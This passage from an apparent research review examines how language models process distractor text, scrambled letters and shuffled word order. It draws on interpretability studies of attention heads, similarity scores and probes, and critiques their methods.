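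Other heads, which attend to the right type of answer, such as a city, gave only about 1% of their attention to unrelated text, compared with 19–27% to a correct answer stated in the text. This supports the claim that some heads select relevant text, but noise can still affect the answer through the rest of the network.

Much of the distractor's effect seems to be indirect. The researchers took the attention heads in the middle third of the network and replaced their outputs at the prediction position with those from a run without the distractor. In four of the five models, this restored 41–90% of the logit that the right answer had lost. Blocking these heads from attending to the distractor raised the logit by at most 0.17. The words of the question come after the distractor and can attend to it, so the distractor may already have changed their vectors by the time the middle heads read them.

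Restoring the outputs isn't a practical defence, because it requires a second run without the distractor and it removed between 33% and 87% of the benefit of a helpful sentence.

#### Heads that contribute less from the question

To find more specific targets, the researchers gave each head $h$ a score:

$$s(h)=\text{average of }\; a_h\cdot\max\!\left(0,\;c_h^{\text{clean}}-c_h^{\text{distracted}}\right).$$

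Here $a_h$ is the share of the head's attention that goes from the prediction position to the distractor, and $c_h$ is the head's direct contribution to the right answer's logit. A head scores highly if it attends to the distractor and contributes less to the right answer's logit when the distractor is present. Kukreja and colleagues call the highest scorers intrusion heads.

The way the researchers chose these heads guaranteed that they would show weaker support for the right answer, but the score doesn't determine where the loss comes from. A head's output is a sum over positions, so the researchers could separate the distractor's contribution from that of everything else.

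| Model | Change in direct support for the right answer | Part from the distractor | Part from the rest of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.06 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.07 | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.25 | +0.07 | −0.32 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.66 | 0.00 | −0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | −2.95 | −0.04 | −2.91 |

(These are raw contributions before the model's final rescaling, so the sizes aren't comparable between models or with the logit shifts above.)

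In every model, the distractor itself did almost nothing to lower the score of the right answer, "Berlin". It raised the score of words like "Computers". "Berlin" lost support because the attention heads contributed less from the question.

In Qwen and GPT-2 XL, part of the loss may occur because the distractor takes attention away from the question. The distractor gained about 0.23 and 0.25 of the heads' attention in these models, and about 0.09 of that came from the words that express the relation, such as "capital". In Llama and Mistral, the distractor gained only about 0.1, nearly all of it from the first token, the usual attention sink. The question kept its share of attention in those two models, so the loss must come mostly from changes in the vectors that the heads read.

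Neutral filler of the same length also caused much of the loss in support. Some of the harm therefore comes from putting text before the question, regardless of its content.

Intrusion heads are not the same group as entrainment heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the top twenty intrusion heads is among the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues found for capital cities. Two random sets of these sizes would share only 0.7 heads on average, so the result doesn't show that the two groups overlap less than chance would predict. Kukreja and colleagues didn't compare the intrusion heads with the shared entrainment heads from the two later studies.

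### Blocking the distractor

If these heads contribute too little from the question, blocking their access to the distractor should help, because it removes what they copy from the distractor and gives the question more weight.

Write a head's output as $o=P+U$, where $P$ comes from the distractor and $U$ from all other positions, and let $a$ be the share of attention on the distractor. Blocking the distractor shrinks the sum in the denominator of the attention weights to $1-a$ of its former size, so every remaining weight grows by a factor of $1/(1-a)$:

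$$o_{\text{masked}}=\frac{U}{1-a},\qquad o_{\text{masked}}-o=-P+\frac{a}{1-a}\,U .$$

If 30% of a head's attention goes to the distractor, blocking it multiplies the other attention weights by $1/0.7\approx 1.43$. For example, suppose the weights are 0.30 on the distractor "Computers are useful", 0.42 on "Germany" and 0.28 on the first token. Masking the distractor raises the weight on "Germany" to 0.60 and the weight on the first token to 0.40.

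These are exactly the weights the head would have had without the distractor, provided its queries and keys haven't changed. Masking therefore undoes the competition for attention within that head, but not any changes the distractor has already made to the vectors at the question.

Kukreja and colleagues tested the two effects separately and together. In GPT-2 XL, with a long distractor, removing $P$ made the right answer about 17% more likely, amplifying $U$ made it about 15% more likely, and doing both made it about 32% more likely. In the four larger models, doing both had a small effect on factual questions, making the right answer anywhere from 2% less likely to 7% more likely.

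The results were much better on longer tasks. The researchers used factual questions to select about ten heads per model, excluding retrieval heads because models need them to read helpful text. They then masked the same heads on four other tasks. On Shi and colleagues' problems, for example, Llama scored 64% without distractors, 47% with distractors, and 59% with both distractors and the mask, a recovery of $12/17\approx 71\%$ of the lost accuracy.

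| Task | Added text | Recovery from masking about ten heads | Recovery from patching in the clean final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' maths problems | Irrelevant quantities | 57.3% | 96.7% |
| Shi and colleagues' maths problems | One irrelevant sentence | 58.5% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA (questions about Wikipedia) | Unrelated paragraphs | 48.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA (questions about medical research) | Unrelated abstracts | 63.3% | 99.3% |
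| Average | | 56.9% | 97.6% |

Masking about 1% of the heads recovered an impressive 57% on average, but the effect is uneven. On HotpotQA, the mask raised accuracy by 20 to 34 points with eight extra paragraphs, but with four the change was between −4 and +4 points. For PubMedQA, the paper's detailed results give a recovery of 45.3% instead of 63.3%, which would lower the average to about 52%. Masking the top twenty intrusion heads, including those that also retrieve helpful information, recovered only 30.5%.

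The 97.6% recovery in the last column doesn't show that the model could have removed the noise itself. To get it, the researchers ran the model without the distractor and, for every token of the answer, copied the residual stream at the prediction position into the distracted run. In Llama, they did this at layer 30 of 32, so near the end that the copy mostly transfers the clean run's answer. The high recovery does confirm that the damage passes through the prediction position, as it must.

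The mask doesn't require a clean run, but the user has to specify which text to block, and deciding what is irrelevant is a large part of filtering. When a prompt contained both a helpful sentence and an irrelevant one, masking both in the intrusion heads made the right answer less likely in Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

### Interference when attention finds the right item

If noise can get through despite selective attention, making attention more selective may not help much. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested this with N-back, a memory task from psychology. The model reads a sequence of letters and must say whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. In 2-back, the last "r" in "r, t, k, r" is not a match, because the earlier "r" is three places back. Gong calls this kind of near miss a lure.

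Fifteen models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters all got worse as N increased, and lures caused most of their errors. In 2-back, the typical model wrongly answered "match" for 79% of lures one place off, compared with 4% of other non-matches.

When models missed a real match, the most important attention heads were attending to something other than the right letter in only 16% of cases in 2-back and 7% in 3-back. Heads that can't distinguish neighbouring positions could therefore explain only a small share of the misses.

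When models mistook a lure for a match, the heads were usually attending to the lure, as expected of heads that search for a matching letter, because the lure is the matching letter. The models also had the information needed to reject it. In 2-back, linear probes distinguished matches from lures almost perfectly (an AUC of 1.00), while the models' own answers barely did (0.63).

Gong then intervened on the models and measured $d'$, the distance between a model's responses to matches and non-matches, in units of their spread. Guessing gives a $d'$ of 0, and the typical model had 0.91 in 4-back.

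| Change to the model | Median change in $d'$ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the attention of the three most important heads | +0.05 |
| Remove half of the information about which letter is at every earlier position except the right one | +0.60 |
| Remove the same number of random directions instead | −0.03 |
| Remove the right letter's information instead | −1.54 |

Removing interference helped in 42 of 43 cases, and it helped larger models more. In 3-back, the $d'$ of Qwen2.5-14B rose from 1.60 to 3.38. Gong's explanation is that many heads in many layers mix in information about the other letters. Sharpening a few heads removes only the interference from those heads, which was already small.

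However, the comparison favours removal, because removal acts on every layer, while sharpening acted on only three heads. Gong also sharpened all heads at once, which was rarely the best setting, but doing so disturbs everything else the model does. More importantly, removal reveals part of the answer. If only the letter N places back is intact, the model no longer has to work out which position matters and can check whether the current letter appears clearly anywhere. Gong acknowledges that removal requires knowing the right position and presents it only as a test of the cause.

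Still, the analysis of the misses doesn't depend on this intervention. It shows that the model can answer wrongly even when a head attends to the right place, which is a problem for any account in which selection by attention is enough to produce the right answer.

### How much of this applies to garbled text

Most of these findings concern readable distractors. The letters in Gong's task are also readable, and each one matters at some point in the sequence. Inserted symbols or fragments of code may affect models differently. "Calculator" lowered the logit of "Berlin" by only 0.2, but the effect of a single word is weak evidence of what a long run of junk would do. Zhang and colleagues found that long runs of junk changed models' answers, but they didn't examine the models' internal computations.

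Kukreja and colleagues' main results are also limited because they come from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no chat training, which are much weaker than the best current models. Liu and Chu found that chat training usually made models less sensitive to an extra sentence, but it never removed the effect on average.

Distractors also come as separate sentences, so a mask can block them without blocking any of the question. In "The capital of Frnace zq is", a mask could safely block "zq", but blocking the fragments of "Frnace" would remove the country's name along with the misspelling.

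## Whether models repair scrambled words from their letters or from the sentence

A model can work out a scrambled word from its letters or from the rest of the sentence. In "Paris is the capital of Frnace", the letters of "Frnace" fit only one English word, and the other words alone point to France, so a model that understands the sentence could have used either clue or both. Joining a word's fragments takes only a few neighbouring tokens, but guessing from the sentence requires the model to read enough of the other words.

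### How people read scrambled words

A popular internet message claims that people can easily read scrambled words as long as the first and last letters stay in place. Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) tested this in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres* by tracking the eye movements of 30 students reading 80 sentences. The researchers swapped letters in every content word longer than four letters, about 40% of all the words.

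| Position of the swap | Example | Words read per minute |
|---|---|---|
| No swap | problem | 255 |
| Inner letters | probelm | 227 |
| End | problme | 189 |
| Beginning | rpoblem | 163 |

The students answered questions about the sentences accurately, but half of them said there were a few words they hadn't understood.

Replacing letters slows reading much more than swapping them does. Rayner and colleagues describe an older experiment in which replacing inner letters with different-looking ones ("prkylem" for "problem") tripled reading time. Since the rest of the sentence is similarly helpful in both cases, they conclude that people can't rely on context alone.

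A single swap also does only mild damage. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge gives the example "Arcdocnig to racreesh at Cragdimbe Utinsivery", which follows the message's rule but is much harder to read.

Language models are also more sensitive to the beginning of a word than to its end. In Yu and colleagues' tests on school maths, Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.5% on clean problems, 76.0% with letters reordered at the end of each word and 62.8% with letters reordered at the beginning. Unlike people, it did no better when only the inner letters moved (59.5%), perhaps because shuffling all the inner letters disrupts a word more than one swap does.

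Reversing every word reduced Llama's accuracy to 1.5%, although a reversed word keeps all its letters in a regular order. GPT-4o still scored 68.3%. So the letters can be enough to identify a word even if a particular model can't use them.

### Varying the letters and the context separately

In *Word Form Matters*, Wang and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a word's letters from that of the surrounding sentence. They took passages from SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions, and chose target words of at least ten letters that the tokenizer keeps whole when unscrambled. Of 20,000 samples, 7,556 qualified. The main experiments used Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters.

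The researchers varied two quantities:

$$\text{scramble ratio}=\frac{\text{inner letters scrambled}}{\text{inner letters in the word}},\qquad \text{context integrity}=\frac{\text{context words kept}}{\text{context words in the original}} .$$

Each took the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which makes 25 combinations. The researchers scrambled a word by shuffling one continuous run of its inner letters. "Relatinioshp" has a scramble ratio of 0.5, because five of the ten inner letters of "relationship" have moved. At a ratio of 0.25, a ten-letter word has only two letters shuffled, which amounts to a single swap of neighbours, much like the swaps that Rayner and colleagues used. To remove context, the researchers replaced words with "_".

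They then measured how closely the scrambled word's last fragment resembled the intact word at each layer $l$:

$$\text{SemRecScore}^{(l)}=\cos\!\left(x^{(l)}_{\text{intact word}},\;x^{(l)}_{\text{last fragment}}\right).$$

The score generally rose from layer to layer and depended heavily on how scrambled the word was. Wang and colleagues describe the repair of mildly scrambled words in full context as near-perfect by the last layer, while fully scrambled words in full context reached only about 0.5. But they also put the gap between the two at 30%, which would mean a score of 0.7 or 0.8 for mild scrambling, so "near-perfect" may be an overstatement. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the score for badly scrambled words fell again in the later layers.

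Removing context made little difference. For mildly scrambled words, the score dropped slightly when every context word was removed, but the curves otherwise almost overlapped. The curves were also nearly identical for fully scrambled words, where context would be most useful. Another Llama model and two Qwen2.5 models gave similar results. Wang and colleagues conclude that models repair scrambled words mainly from the form of the word, with context playing a minimal role.

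They contrast this with people, who in their view recognize words by overall shape and rely more on context when the shape isn't enough. The contrast is weak because they tested no people. They cite Kevin Larson, a reading researcher, for the claim about shape, but Larson (2005), in *Rscheearch Shmecsearch*, reports a consensus that people recognize words by processing their letters in parallel. They also cite an eye-tracking paper by Rayner and colleagues for a claim about the prefrontal cortex, which that paper doesn't mention.

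### What the similarity score can miss

The result on context depends on what the researchers compared the scrambled word with. The paper doesn't say whether the model read the intact word in the full passage or in the passage with blanks, but it was probably the latter. Unscrambled words scored about the same at every level of context, and close to 1 in the full passage. If the model had always read the intact word in the full passage, removing the context around an unscrambled word should have lowered its score.

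Using the same context for both words is reasonable because it prevents the blanks from counting as failed repair. It also doesn't necessarily hide the effect of context. The model can identify the intact word without the sentence, so if it needs the sentence to identify the scrambled one, removing the sentence should make its states for the two words less similar.

But the blanks may also push them together. After a long row of blanks, the model probably expects another blank whichever word it has just read, and this shared expectation makes the two states more alike. Suppose each state consists of a shared part and a part of length 1 that represents the word, at right angles to the shared part. With the full context, let the shared part have length 1 and the two word parts a similarity of 0.50. Without context, let the shared part grow to 1.41 and the similarity of the word parts fall to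 0.25. The scores are then

$$\frac{1^2+0.50}{1^2+1}=0.75\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1.41^2+0.25}{1.41^2+1}\approx 0.75 .$$

The score could stay the same even if the similarity of the word parts halved. The paper doesn't show that this happened, but the score can't rule it out.

Many of the removed words also couldn't have helped. In the example with "relatinioshp", the passage continues "with the dictator at management level". A decoder model has no access to those words when it processes the scrambled one, so replacing them with blanks can't change the score. They could still help once the model has read them. People look back more often when words are scrambled. In Rayner and colleagues' experiment, 21.5% of eye fixations went backwards when the first letters were swapped, compared with 15.0% in normal text. A decoder can't revise the vector at an earlier position, but later positions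 can combine the fragments with the words that follow them. The score measures only the last fragment, so it wouldn't reflect any later repair.

The last layer is also poorly suited to measuring which word the model has recognized, because its state mainly determines the next token. Two different words can lead to the same prediction, and the late fall in the 70-billion-parameter model might reflect a change in prediction rather than a failure to recognize the word.

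Wang and colleagues checked whether a lower score goes with a larger change in the model's predictions. It did almost every time when they compared fully scrambled words with unscrambled ones. But an unscrambled word is identical to the intact word, so the model's predictions don't change and the score should be 1, which means any damage to the other word produces agreement. Comparisons between two scrambled versions are better evidence, and agreement there was lower when the versions differed less.

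### Attention to a word's own fragments

To find out how models use the letters, Wang and colleagues measured the attention from a word's last fragment to all of its fragments, including itself:

$$\text{AttentionSelf}=\sum_{h}\sum_{t\in T}A_h(t_{\text{last}},t).$$

$T$ is the set of fragments and $A_h$ is the attention weight in head $h$. This sum rose with the amount of scrambling in every layer of all three models. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the pattern looked much the same without any context.

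In the smallest model, three attention heads in the last layer attended strongly to the target word at every level of scrambling, and two in the first layer did so whenever the word was scrambled. More heads did so as scrambling increased, but the overall pattern stayed stable. Wang and colleagues call these heads form-sensitive and think they specialize in processing the form of words.

The measure is biased towards this result because it adds up the attention weights on a word's fragments without adjusting for how many there are. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens, regardless of the words' form. A word that is one token when intact gets 0.01, but about 0.05 when scrambling splits it into five. More severe scrambling probably also produces more fragments, so the same bias could explain why attention rises with each level of scrambling.

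Heads that always attend to the previous token would show an even larger jump. Their score would rise from almost 0 at an intact word, where the previous token belongs to a different word and doesn't count, to almost 1 at the last fragment of a scrambled word, where the previous token is another fragment. The two heads in the first layer could be such heads.

The three heads in the last layer have a different problem. An unscrambled word has only one token here, so for its position, attending to "its fragments" means attending to itself. A head that scores highly even on unscrambled words may favour its own position.

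Comparing each scrambled word with a correctly spelled word split into as many fragments, as Tsuji and colleagues did for typo neurons, would remove most of the bias. If attention were still higher for the scrambled word, the heads would be responding to its spelling rather than to the number of fragments.

Experiments by Yang and colleagues and in *Tracing Typos in LLMs* still suggest that models need attention between fragments. These experiments used interventions, so their results don't depend on how anyone adds up attention weights.

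Wang and colleagues also compared the parts of each layer in their smallest model. The attention heads' output raised the similarity score early on, while the MLP layers' output often lowered it slightly. The researchers infer that MLP layers can't merge fragments because these layers process each position separately. That doesn't follow, since attention can first bring the earlier fragments to the last position, as Busigin and Pinter found. Repairing a word may also require an MLP layer to add something that the intact word doesn't need, and the repair itself would then make the layer's output differ between the two runs.

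### Other evidence from damaged text

A model can use both the letters and the sentence to recover a word whose inner letters are scrambled, but only the sentence to recover a deleted word. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, scrambling did less harm than deletion, so models evidently get something from the letters. Moffett and Dhingra (2025), in *Close or Cloze?*, found that open models that are better at recovering damaged words without context also tend to be better at recovering them in context. We would expect this if both tasks depend on reading the letters, although more capable models may also just be better at both.

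Experiments by Zhu and colleagues suggest that models need the fragments of misspelled words, even though they are damaged. When the researchers reduced attention to tokens whose internal states were far from the average, which often include these fragments, accuracy fell by as much as 31 points on school maths. However, the first token of a prompt usually has an extreme state too, so the method may also have disrupted the attention sink.

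In another test, the researchers ran maths problems containing typos but gave the model the attention pattern from the clean problems. This made all four models worse, three of them by a statistically clear margin, which suggests that misdirected attention was not the only problem. For Llama-3.1-8B, typos had lowered the score by 34 points, and the clean attention pattern lowered it by about 14 more. Restoring the clean token vectors as well recovered 45–71% of the loss in Llama, Mistral and Gemma.

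A model can't fix a typo just by attending to the right part of the sentence. Zhu and colleagues explain that correct attention doesn't help when the content it retrieves is damaged. The attention pattern from clean text may also interfere with joining fragments, because most words in that text weren't broken up.

One of their comparisons suggests that the sentence still matters. They replaced words with others that sound the same, as speech-recognition software sometimes does. Each replacement is spelled correctly, so only the sentence can show that it is wrong. Llama-3.3-70B solved 95% of the clean maths problems and 93–94% of those with sound-alike words, but only 79% of those with swapped letters. Each test used 100 examples, and some of the replaced words may not have affected the answer. Even so, the model seems to handle a wrong word well when the sentence makes the meaning clear.

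The typo neurons that Tsuji and colleagues found in the middle layers may also use context from the sentence, though the evidence for this is indirect.

### How often the letters leave a choice

A model can repair a scrambled word with little help from the sentence if only one English word fits the letters. Sperduti and Moreo measured how often this happens in the British National Corpus. They kept each word's first and last letters in place and put the inner letters in alphabetical order, so that "form" and "from" both became "form". A reader who ignores the order of the inner letters can't tell such words apart from their letters alone.

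When the researchers sorted the letters of each word but left the first and last in place, only 1,372 of the 1,094,782 different words in the corpus, about one in 800, had the same sorted form as another word. When they sorted all the letters, the number rose to 13,904.

These figures understate how often the problem comes up because they count each word once, however common it is. The 1,372 words occur 1,828 times each on average, or about 2.5 million times in total, which is about one word in 40 in a corpus of roughly 100 million words. When all the letters are sorted, the total is about 36 million, or more than a third of the text. Keeping the first and last letters in place therefore removes most of the ambiguity.

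In many of these pairs, one word is far more common than the other. "Part" shares its sorted form with "prat", and "course" with "Crusoe". A model that always guessed the more common word would usually be right, even without reading the sentence.

Sperduti and Moreo tested whether the rest of the sentence could determine which word was right. They hid the ambiguous word in about 2.55 million sentences and checked whether BERT, which reads the text on both sides of a gap, scored the right word above the other candidates. It did so 96.58% of the time. They don't report how often guessing the more common word would have been right, so it is hard to tell how much of BERT's success came from context.

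Results for particular words are more informative:

| Hidden word | Alternative | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| cloud | could | 99.9% |
| form | from | 99.7% |
| enquire | Enrique | 47.5% |
| spectre | sceptre | 39.1% |

"Cloud" and "form" are much rarer than "could" and "from", so BERT couldn't have got them right by guessing the more common word. Grammar makes both choices easy, because a noun such as "cloud" rarely fits where "could" does. "Spectre" and "sceptre" are both nouns, so BERT has to choose between them by meaning. It also made mistakes where grammar should have helped, such as choosing "from" in "form your own use card".

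The test shows how much information the sentence contains, but it doesn't show that models use it to read scrambled words. BERT received a gap instead of the scrambled word, and all the other words were intact. In fully scrambled text, the surrounding words would be scrambled too. A decoder would also have only the words before the gap, at least at first.

Sperduti and Moreo also trained small BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia and tested them on GLUE, a standard set of language tasks. The model trained on clean text averaged 0.712, and the one trained on text with each word's inner letters sorted averaged 0.675. After four times as much training, the second model reached 0.709. A model trained on text with all of each word's letters sorted stayed at 0.694. They conclude that sorting the inner letters preserves most of the information in a text, while sorting all the letters destroys some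 of it.

The comparison somewhat favors the scrambled text, because the clean model didn't get the extra training. More importantly, sorting changes a word the same way every time. "Embedding" always becomes "ebddeimng", so the model can learn this as the normal spelling without connecting it to the original. As Sperduti and Moreo acknowledge, this differs from how human readers cope with scrambled letters. The experiment shows that language contains enough information without the order of the inner letters, but it doesn't show how a model trained on normal text reads "relatinioshp".

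### Which words need the sentence

The two studies' findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies mostly concern different words. Wang and colleagues used words of at least ten letters, and few words that long share their first letter, last letter and set of inner letters with another word. Among Sperduti and Moreo's published examples of words that become identical when their inner letters are sorted, the longest pair is the nine-letter "rewarding" and "redrawing". Wang and colleagues' finding that context hardly matters may therefore apply to long words but not short ones.

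| Damaged text | What the letters show | What the sentence can add |
|---|---|---|
| "relatinioshp" | Only "relationship" fits | Little |
| "ecepxt" | "Except" and "expect" both fit | Usually enough grammar to choose |
| "from" in place of "form" | An ordinary word, but the wrong one | The only sign of a mistake |
| "sceptre" in place of "spectre" | An ordinary word, but the wrong one | A choice only if the topic is clear |
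| A deleted word | Nothing | A guess |
| "41" in place of "14" | A valid number, but the wrong one | Usually nothing |

"From" and "form" are a special case because scrambling either one produces the other. In "She filled in the from", the tokenizer produces an ordinary token for "from", so there are no odd fragments to signal an error. The model has to detect from the rest of the sentence that the word doesn't fit, then find a similar one that does. The letters still help by narrowing the choice from everything a person might fill in to one word.

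The letters of a badly scrambled long word may fit only one word, yet the similarity score stops at about 0.5. If the score is a fair measure of repair, these models don't fully work out the word from its letters, even with the help of the sentence.

"Ecepxt" would make a better test than any of the words in Wang and colleagues' experiment because it can be unscrambled as either "except" or "expect". Researchers could give a decoder "Everyone came ecepxt" and "What did you ecepxt", then copy the state at the scrambled word's last fragment into a neutral prompt to repeat the word, as Kaplan and colleagues did with rare words. If the model repeated "except" in the first case and "expect" in the second, it must have used the sentence to choose. Replacing the earlier words with blanks should then make it favour the same word both times. If it favoured the same word even with the sentences intact,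 the state at the last fragment would contain a repair based on the letters alone, and any use of the sentence would have to come later.

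## Whether models restore word order or work from loose keywords

A model can recover every word of a garbled sentence and still misunderstand it. The same words can mean different things in a different order, as in "The lawyer saved the author" and "The author saved the lawyer." When words are out of order, a model might internally restore the order before answering a question about the text. Or it might treat the words as loose keywords and combine them with the question to find the most likely answer.

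Duan and colleagues think that after a model extracts the keywords from a string found by automated search, it rebuilds the sentence by working out their proper order as it reads the question.

### What loose keywords can answer

One example begins "Brandon sold 86 geckos last year. He sold twice that many the year before." With the noise removed, the version found by search reads "twice geckos year before last sold Brandon He".

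The fourteen words of the original can be rearranged to make a different statement: "Brandon sold 86 geckos the year before. He sold twice that many last year." Loose keywords are enough to answer a question only if both versions give the same answer.

| Question | Answer, original | Answer, years swapped | Are loose keywords enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sold geckos? | Brandon | Brandon | Yes |
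| How many did he sell in the two years together? | 258 | 258 | Yes, with some arithmetic |
| How many did he sell last year? | 86 | 172 | No |
| How many did he sell the year before? | 172 | 86 | No |
| In which year did he sell more? | The year before | Last year | No |

NUS Computing presents the example with a question about how many geckos Brandon sold the year before, and suggests that this question helps the model infer how the keywords are related. The answer, 172, depends on word order. But a model could also get it by doubling the only number in the text, since the answer to a maths problem is seldom a number already given in it. The searched version also has "twice" close to "year before", so a model that relied on neighbouring words would link them correctly without restoring the word order. Asking about last year would be a better test, because doubling the number would then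 give the wrong answer.

People could probably solve some of Duan and colleagues' 100 maths problems from loose keywords, but not others. To sort them, researchers could give people each problem's keywords in alphabetical order, along with the question. If models did as well on the problems that people couldn't solve this way as on the rest, the models would have to be using more than loose keywords.

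### Similarity to the clean text

Duan and colleagues' main evidence for rebuilding comes from comparing a model's internal states in two runs. One run used the searched string and the other used the clean text, each followed by the same question. In the three examples they show, the states became more alike as the model read the question, especially at the words most relevant to the answer.

Duan and colleagues describe this as a comparison of the two contexts, the string and the clean text. But in a decoder model, the states at the context's positions can't change once the model has moved on to the question, so the similarity would stay the same if the vectors came only from those positions. The vectors must therefore come at least partly from the question. They don't specify which vectors they compared, but the most likely candidates are the state at the latest token, which they used to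 measure token importance, and an average over all the tokens so far.

With either choice, the similarity could rise even if the model had understood nothing of the string. At the latest token, both runs have just read the same word, preceded by the same part of the question. An average over all tokens includes more and more question tokens as the model reads on. Suppose the average vectors of the two contexts have a similarity of 0.2, and the question is as long as the context. If the question's average vector is the same in both runs, has the same length as the contexts' and is at right angles to them, the overall similarity rises to

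$$\frac{0.2+1}{1+1}=0.6 .$$

A control would compare the searched string with an unrelated clean text, again with the same question placed after each. If the similarity rose just as much, the question alone would explain the result.

An even better control for the gecko example would be the clean text with the years swapped. If the model had rebuilt the right sentence, its states for the searched string should become closer to those for the original than to those for the swapped version. The difference might be tiny, though, because overall similarity is a weak measure of who did what.

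Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, tested this with 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author". They compared the models' internal states at the final full stop, where a decoder has read the whole sentence. In Llama 2, GPT-2 and Persimmon, the state for this sentence was more similar to the state for "The author saved the lawyer" than to the one for "The author was saved by the lawyer", which means the same as the original. BERT gave the same result when they used a special token that represents the whole sentence. But people who rated the sentences judged the two with the same meaning to be more alike.

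The models did encode some information about who did what. In a harder test with twelve sentence structures, linear probes were mostly less than 60% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. But a classifier using the attention weights of a single BERT head reached 79%. The researchers didn't test the attention heads of the other models, and none of the models had chat training.

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, found something similar when they compared 16 models. They measured the distances between sentences in each model's representations and how well those distances agreed between models. Giving one model "The president advised the doctor" and the other "The doctor advised the president" barely changed the agreement. So a garbled text could produce states very similar to the clean text's even if the model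 had reversed who did what to whom.

NUS Computing describes the model as transforming the string in real time once the question appears. By then the string's own states are fixed, but the question's tokens can still draw information from them. A model could therefore link "twice" to "the year before" because the question asks about that year, without putting the rest of the sentence in order. This would go beyond matching loose keywords, and it fits the filter heads that Sen Sharma and colleagues found, which select an item when the question comes after the list.

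### Decoded words and a parse tree

Duan and colleagues also applied the logit lens to middle-layer states. For the gecko string, this produced "brandon He sold he 86 sold twice sold twice sold last twice year sold". They point out that some words, such as "He sold" and "sold twice", are now in their original order.

The logit lens mostly shows the model's prediction for the next word, though. If "sold" appeared recently in the text, the model is likely to predict it after "He", whether or not it has worked out the sentence. The decoded words also don't include "before", which is needed to tell the two years apart.

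The number 86 appears in the decoded words but not in the denoised keywords. Duan and colleagues may have lost it when they removed the noise, or the model may have memorized it, because the problem comes from GSM8K, a public dataset.

The other printed example starts from a sentence about Ruiz's monthly salary. Most of the decoded words keep the garbled order, with "a" repeated between them, but the final words, "receives a salary", restore part of the original. Two chosen examples can't show how often this happens. To measure it, researchers could count how many neighbouring word pairs from the clean text appear among the decoded words, then repeat the count with a model that reads the same keywords in a different random order.

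The remaining internal evidence is a dependency parse, a tree that links each word to the word it depends on grammatically. In "EcoGardens launched an initiative", both "EcoGardens" and "initiative" depend on "launched". Duan and colleagues trained a linear probe on ordinary English sentences to predict the number of links between any two words from their internal states:

$$d_{ij}\approx\lVert W(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2 .$$

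Here $d_{ij}$ is the number of links between words $i$ and $j$ in the tree, $h_i$ and $h_j$ are their internal states, and training sets the matrix $W$. For example, "EcoGardens" and "initiative" are two links apart. Researchers can then draw a tree from all the distances the probe estimates.

They applied the probe to Llama-3-8B's states for one searched string, whose clean version is "EcoGardens launched a new sustainable packaging initiative". They read a highlighted part of the resulting tree as "EcoGardens proceeded initiative that launched one sustainable pack". This reading has many of the right words, but the subject of "launched" is the initiative instead of EcoGardens. If the model had rebuilt the sentence, it should have got this relationship right.

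This method also produces a tree for any input, even random words, and a tree for a long string has many parts to choose from. Duan and colleagues don't report how accurate the trees are. They could compare how often the links of the clean sentence appear in the trees of all 200 searched strings with how often they appear when the same tokens are shuffled.

### Writing the sentence out

The strongest evidence that the strings preserve word order comes from a simpler test, in which Duan and colleagues asked for a translation into natural language. The output matched the original exactly, in both words and order, for 56% of the invented facts and 66% of the maths problems.

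This result is less surprising given that the search rewarded it. The models may also have remembered GSM8K problems from training, which could help explain why more of the maths problems than the invented facts came out exactly right, even though the maths problems are longer.

A model that can write out the original sentence may still not rebuild it before answering a question about it. Duan and colleagues don't name the model that did the translating, but suppose it performed like the two models used in the search, which answered 74% of the clean maths problems. If those two models restored 66% of the strings and then solved them at their usual rate, they should have answered about $0.66\times0.74\approx49\%$ correctly, or more if they sometimes succeeded without restoring the text. They actually answered 31%. The 49% estimate assumes that the restored problems are about as hard as the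 others.

Writing also makes restoration easier, because a model that has written "Brandon sold 86" can use those words to choose the next one. A model that answers immediately can't do this. As Zhuo and colleagues found with inserted characters, models do some of their cleaning as they write the answer.

### Older evidence for loose keywords

The idea that models work from loose keywords became popular around 2021, when most research concerned BERT-type models. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha and colleagues (2021) trained such models on sentences with words shuffled to various degrees, and found that the models still did well after further training on specific language tasks. They concluded that BERT-type models owed most of their success to statistics about which words occur together, and that the field needed more demanding tests.

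Other researchers shuffled the words only at test time. *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (2025) cites 2021 work by Pham and colleagues as evidence that models could still perform language tasks on scrambled sentences.

These results may reflect the tasks more than the models. If a film review contains "dreadful" and "boring", a model can usually classify it without using word order. A recent analysis suggests that models do learn less about grammar from shuffled sentences. In BERT, probes recover a grammatical relation less well the further apart the two words are, and *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) found that a simple curve described this decline well (a median $R^2$ of 0.777, where 1 would be a perfect fit). For one of Sinha and colleagues' models trained on shuffled sentences, the fit was only 0.102, so that model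 had apparently not learned the usual grammatical pattern, which the tasks of the time hardly required.

There was contrary evidence even then. According to *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026), Ettinger showed in 2020 that scrambling a sentence made models worse at predicting a missing word. To predict the exact word, a model has to use the other words' roles in the sentence.

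### Word order in newer models

Wu and Khosla gave intact sentences to one model and altered versions of them to another. Shuffled sentences became less similar to the intact ones in later layers, the opposite of what we would expect if models automatically put shuffled words back in order.

| Version given to the second model | Agreement between the models |
|---|---|
| Intact | 0.47 |
| Paraphrased | 0.44 |
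| All words shuffled | 0.22 |
| Content words only, shuffled | 0.21 |

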